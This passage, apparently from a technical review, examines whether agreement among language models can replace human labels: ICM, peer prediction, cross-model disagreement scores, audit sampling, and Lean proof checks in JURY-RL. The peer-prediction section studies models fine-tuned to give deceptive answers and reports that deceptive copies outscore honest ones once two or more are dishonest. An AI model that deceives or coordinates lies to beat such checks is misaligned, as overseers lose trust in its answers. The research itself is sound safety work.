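| Author's gender | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

For three of the tasks, the dataset labels are the true answers, and ICM came within about a point of them. It also beat an ordinary vote among GPT-4o's answers on every task, but that comparison changes the labelling model as well as the method. For Alpaca, the dataset labels are individual people's preferences, and accuracy means agreement with the majority of four other human judgments. ICM's lead there shows that its labels were a better guide to common opinion than one person's label, but not that the preferred responses were better in any other way.

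The gender task comes closest of these to a question that people cannot answer. People who tried it were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data. But the pretrained model already had the ability, and ICM only brought it out. A research question that neither people nor the model can answer would be much harder.

Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of responses, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of an assistant whose reward model was trained on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they also measure a model's preferences.

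ICM fails when the pretrained model has no strong representation of the concept behind the labels. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than chance. It can recover the model's general standard for a good poem, but not a particular reader's preference. ICM also needs its penalty for contradictions on some tasks. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label.

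*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. They favour sets of labels to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and pretraining on a very large amount of text makes the model a good guide to which patterns are likely. By the same reasoning, a misconception that fits with the rest of what the model has learned should also score well.

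Later tests were less favourable to this family of methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with noticeable features unrelated to truth, and every method it tested performed worse on them. For example, if half the claims were formal and half casual, labels based on style could be as predictable as labels based on truth. The methods were also often overconfident on questions of value, where no label is simply correct. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem.

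### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards an answer for the information it gives about other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer $A_t$ is, first without seeing another model's answer $A_s$ and then after seeing it. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

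$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, it scores −0.69. The method repeats this for all pairs of answers.

Unlike a vote, this score gives almost nothing for agreement that the expert predicted. If nearly every model compares time to a river and the expert gives that answer a 99% chance, another river comparison can score at most 0.01. But shared habits can still raise the score when the expert doesn't predict them. On the random strings, for example, one model's letter could help predict another's even though neither letter is correct.

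Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other, no model can expect to gain by being the only one to misreport its answer. A large and varied group of models and experts can make up for some differences in those beliefs. An honest answer here is the one the model actually has, which may be wrong, so if every model has learned the same misconception, their honest answers will repeat it.

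The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on rankings from a 7-billion-parameter judge that rated each answer directly. Peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not learned to deceive. The results are evidence that peer prediction can recover knowledge a model was withholding, but they don't show that it can supply knowledge the model lacks.

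A larger expert can make the method worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. An honest witness makes more difference to a weaker juror than to a capable one, who can work out most of the case alone. Users of the method would need a few labelled questions to choose a suitable expert.

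Peer prediction can also fail when too many models are dishonest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues criticize majority voting for relying on a truthful majority, but their own method sometimes needs one too. Their theorems do not cover models that coordinate their lies.

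The method worked best in subjects with definite answers. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models tended to score higher on the topics where they were less accurate.

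## How can one test whether agreement is usable before training on it?

Before training on agreement, a practitioner can label a random sample of the training questions and measure how often the majority answer is right at each level of agreement. This takes a few hundred labels. The result applies only to the current models and to questions that people can answer. Recent audits show that the result can differ greatly between models on the same benchmark. An outside check, such as a proof checker, can catch some wrong majority answers, but it also makes mistakes.

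### An audit in five steps

Suppose a company has 20,000 unlabelled chemistry questions with short answers, and three models whose votes could supply the labels. An audit could go as follows:

1. Write the program that decides whether two answers are equal, with rules for units, rounding and unreadable responses. Have a person check its decisions on a few dozen pairs of answers.
2. Draw a few hundred of the 20,000 questions at random, and have chemists answer them without seeing the models' answers.
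3. Collect the models' votes with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples as in training. Measure the majority answer's accuracy separately for unanimous votes, clear majorities and narrow ones.
4. List every wrong answer that more than one model gave, and look for the cause.
5. Compare the vote's accuracy with that of each model alone on the same questions.

The sample has to be random because questions that already have answers are often easier than the rest. If unanimous answers turn out to be reliable and narrow majorities do not, the company can train on the unanimous answers and discard or label the questions with narrow majorities.

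The list of wrong answers shows how concentrated the errors are, which determines the $1/L$ threshold above which agreement rules out an error. It also reveals faults that the company can fix. For example, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a GPQA question on which four models all chose D although the answer key says B, so the key may be wrong.

Ding also shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Whatever option D contained, both models chose it about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Samples can therefore agree partly because they all use the same option order. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this.

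Comparing the vote's accuracy with each model's own can rule out voting. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's majority vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier benchmarks, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. If one of the company's models is clearly better than the others, its answers alone will probably make better labels than the vote.

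### How many labels are enough?

Suppose the labelled sample includes 100 questions with unanimous votes, and every unanimous answer is right. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ questions is $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 3% and 100 questions, this is 4.8%, so a panel that is wrong 3% of the time would still get a perfect result about once in 20 audits. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest error rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

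$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the panel is unanimous on 10,000 of the 20,000 questions, a 3% error rate would put 300 wrong labels into training. The table shows the upper limit for other sample sizes and results.

| Unanimous questions labelled | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

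These are one-sided upper limits on the error rate. Many papers report two-sided intervals, whose upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.6% for no errors in 100.

If a panel is unanimous on 40% of questions, it takes about 250 random questions to get 100 unanimous votes. The company can save labels by collecting the votes first, then drawing 100 questions at random from the unanimous ones and fewer from each of the other levels of agreement. To calculate overall accuracy, it must weight the accuracy at each level by that level's share of the 20,000 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and 100 variations on ten problems contain much less information than 100 separate problems.

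### When high agreement means little

Ding's audit shows that agreement can be a poor guide to correctness. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, using GPQA and AIME questions. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 sets of results, covering eight combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The table shows four of the GPQA results. In the third row, the students asked the model to reason step by step.

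| Model | Majority correct, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority correct on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

Keeping only GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would raise label accuracy from 48% to just 52%. The same rule works much better for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another, even a closely related one.

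GPT-4.1 is old, and the main study included no models trained to reason before answering. In a smaller test with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question, Ding found a similar contrast among newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%. With so few questions, the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

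Models from different companies also shared some errors. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which could be chance.

Ding suggests that confident errors reflect a bias that the models share. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers would arise if the samples were independent. For each question, they estimated from a model's other runs how often it gives each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. The simulated majorities were 81–93% as large as the real ones on GPQA and 59–78% as large on AIME. When the wrong votes were instead spread evenly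 over the wrong answers, the simulated majorities were only 34–55% as large as the real ones.

A model that tends to repeat one wrong answer to each question would therefore produce most of the agreement on GPQA. This can be consistent with Ding's explanation, because a bias in the training data may cause the repetition. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their method whether it does, but the label is wrong in either case.

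The unexplained agreement on AIME probably comes from the students' prompts. Each student wrote a different one, so the samples in one run could share a preference that other runs lacked. When Zhang and colleagues tested five open models with one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks, as expected, because repeated samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as a contrast between GPT-4.1 and the open models, but acknowledge that the sampling procedures also differed. An audit that uses a different prompt from training could therefore find different wrong majorities.

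### When every model is wrong

Chen's audit counts the questions on which every model in a pool fails. If $\beta$ is the share of such questions, no vote or other rule for choosing among the models' answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. On MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, so the ceiling is 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect rule could gain 11.2 points. Real rules may gain far less. On an easier set of questions, Chen tested four programs that try to pick the right model for each question, and none reliably beat the best single model.

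The format of the questions strongly affects this count. Of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, none was missed by all 52 models in the pool. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions.

Pool size can explain much of the difference between Chen's zero and Ding's result, in which all four models missed 6 of 46 multiple-choice GPQA questions. A pool of 52 models is far more likely than a pool of four to include a lucky guess. One lucky model doesn't make the majority answer right, so Chen's zero is weak evidence of the quality of labels from a vote. The company should measure the error rate of votes by the same panel that will supply its labels.

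### Does a model from another family catch more errors?

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer without writing one of its own. If the answer has $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and the second model gives each one probability $p_v$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

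where $x$ is the question. A high score means that the second model finds the answer improbable. For example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one 73% of the time, compared with 59% when the score was the first model's own uncertainty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty sometimes worked better. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two detects errors more reliably, but it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

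On MMLU, the score worked about equally well whether or not the second model was more capable than the first. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on knowledge questions, the second model only needs a different architecture. In the later study by Gorbett and colleagues, however, choosing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

The two studies measure different things. A second model can accept many of the first model's errors even if its uncertainty ranks errors above correct answers on average. The earlier evidence for diversity is also indirect. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B was slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B at detecting the errors of a smaller model from its own Llama family (82% against 79% on the same measure). The company should therefore choose the models for its panel by measuring their errors rather than by who developed them.

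### Why the audit has to be repeated

Training can make a panel's votes unanimous without making them more accurate. Suppose a panel votes on 250 labelled questions. It is unanimous on 100 and right on all of them, and its majority is right on 90 of the other 150. If training then makes every vote unanimous without changing any majority answer, the 60 wrong answers become unanimous too, and the error rate of unanimous answers rises from zero to 24%.

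The majority's accuracy can also change during training. *JURY-RL* tracked the votes of Qwen2.5-7B as it trained. The share of questions with a correct majority rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. The share with a wrong majority but at least one correct rollout rose from 7.6% to 9.3%, then fell to 5.4%.

Repeating an audit takes little work because the labels stay valid and only the votes need replacing. The company has to keep the labelled questions out of training, and should set some aside for a final test if it uses the others to decide when to stop training. ZeroCoder readjusts its selection rule before every training step, using ten labelled problems.

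### Questions that nobody can label

If the chemists can answer only 60% of the sampled questions, the audit measures the vote's error rate only on questions they can answer. Even if that rate is at most 3%, the rate over all the questions could be as high as 42%, because the vote might be wrong on every question the chemists couldn't answer. Agreement can be much less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones. When Liu's four models were unanimous, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% on GPQA.

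A classifier trained on labelled errors doesn't solve this problem. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. When the training and test claims came from the same dataset, it ranked a false claim more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. On other datasets, the figure fell to about 64%, and for some pairs of models it was below the 50% expected from guessing.

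They also propose a test that needs no labels, in which models judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". One claim in each pair must be false, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The test then shows that they share an error on at least 6% of pairs, while the real rate is 10%.

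The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2–11%. The company can therefore use the test to reject a panel, but a good result doesn't show that the panel is reliable.

### Letting a proof checker decide

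*JURY-RL* changes TTRL by requiring a proof before it rewards the majority answer. It uses Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical proof. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model translates the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, making up to eight attempts.
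3. A third model checks whether the translation means the same as the original.
4. A fourth model tries up to 16 times to write a proof, and Lean checks each one.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the candidate answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If not, a fallback rule sets the rewards.

Checking only the most common answer saves computation and loses little. In about 80% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the eight solutions was right, and checking the two or three most common answers did not improve the trained model.

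A missing proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. The fallback rule, called ResZero, therefore gives the majority answer a small penalty and compares the remaining solutions with each other. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the votes. For a solution with a different answer, let $z_i$ be the share of the other dissenting solutions that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$ over all the dissenters. The rewards are

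$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer,} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer,} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$ in the experiments. The term $c\alpha^2$ makes the rewards add up to zero.

If four solutions answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9, and Lean has not accepted a proof of 12, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −0.02 for each 12, +0.84 for each 15 and −2.42 for the 9. The rule barely penalizes the majority answer. It mainly promotes the second most common answer, which also has no proof, and suppresses the rarest one. If the other four solutions all gave different answers, each would get an advantage of +1 and each majority solution −1. If all eight solutions agree on an answer without a proof, every reward is zero, so training neither reinforces nor corrects that answer.

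The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge, after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof check, zero reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
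| Proof check, majority rewarded without a proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did better than the other label-free methods and about as well as training on true answers. But these comparisons may be imprecise. A method that rewards the majority answer whether or not it has a proof gives the same rewards as an ordinary majority vote, yet the two methods' scores differ by 4.3 points for the smallest model and 7.2 for the largest. Either the code does something the paper doesn't describe, or results vary by several points from run to run. JURY-RL's lead over the majority vote is only 1.0 to 2.8 points, smaller than either gap.

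The paper also gives conflicting results for mathematics alone. Its five mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-7B average 46.9% for JURY-RL and 48.4% for true answers, but a separate summary lists JURY-RL as higher, at 48.1% to 46.6%.

### When the translation is wrong

On the training problems, the proof check accepted 88.0% of the correct answers it saw, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. A 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. *JURY-RL* attributes the proof check's false approvals to translation errors, because Lean itself accepts only valid proofs.

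One of the paper's problems is to find the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ for positive $x$ and $y$ with $3x+4y<72$. The correct answer is 1,152. A careless translation might include only the claim that the expression never exceeds the candidate answer. If the vote had chosen 1,200, that claim would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, although 1,200 is not the maximum. A correct translation must also include the claim that the expression can reach the candidate answer.

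At the start of training, the proof check approved the majority answer on 53.0% of questions, but the majority was right on only 50.9%, so the check approved a wrong answer on at least 2.1% of questions. JURY-RL also stores each result to save time, so a wrongly approved answer can earn a reward every time the question comes up again.

A check's approvals become less reliable as questions get harder. Suppose it approves 88% of correct majority answers and 16% of wrong ones. If half of the majority answers are correct, 85% of the approved answers are correct. If only a fifth are, the figure falls to 58%. An audit should therefore label a sample of approved answers at each level of difficulty.

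Other translation failures only reduce the number of proofs. The translating model produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test set for theorem provers, but for only 66.7% in AIME 2025. Proof checking is also slow. At the start of training, it added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, although reusing stored results later reduced the delay.

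### Retrieval as the check for facts

For factual claims, retrieved documents could replace the proof. A program would search for evidence about the majority claim and reward the claim only if the documents support it. Amatya and colleagues found that a search-based checker's approvals were much more reliable than its rejections, so a failed search should count as undecided, like a missing proof in JURY-RL. A document that contradicts the claim is better grounds for a penalty.

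Retrieval has a similar translation problem, because the program has to turn the claim into a search and decide whether a passage is about the same thing. A page about another person with the same name could seem to confirm a false birthplace. Documents can also repeat a misconception that the models learned from similar text, in which case the vote and the check are both wrong. Using sources that the models are unlikely to have trained on, such as recent official records, would reduce this risk.
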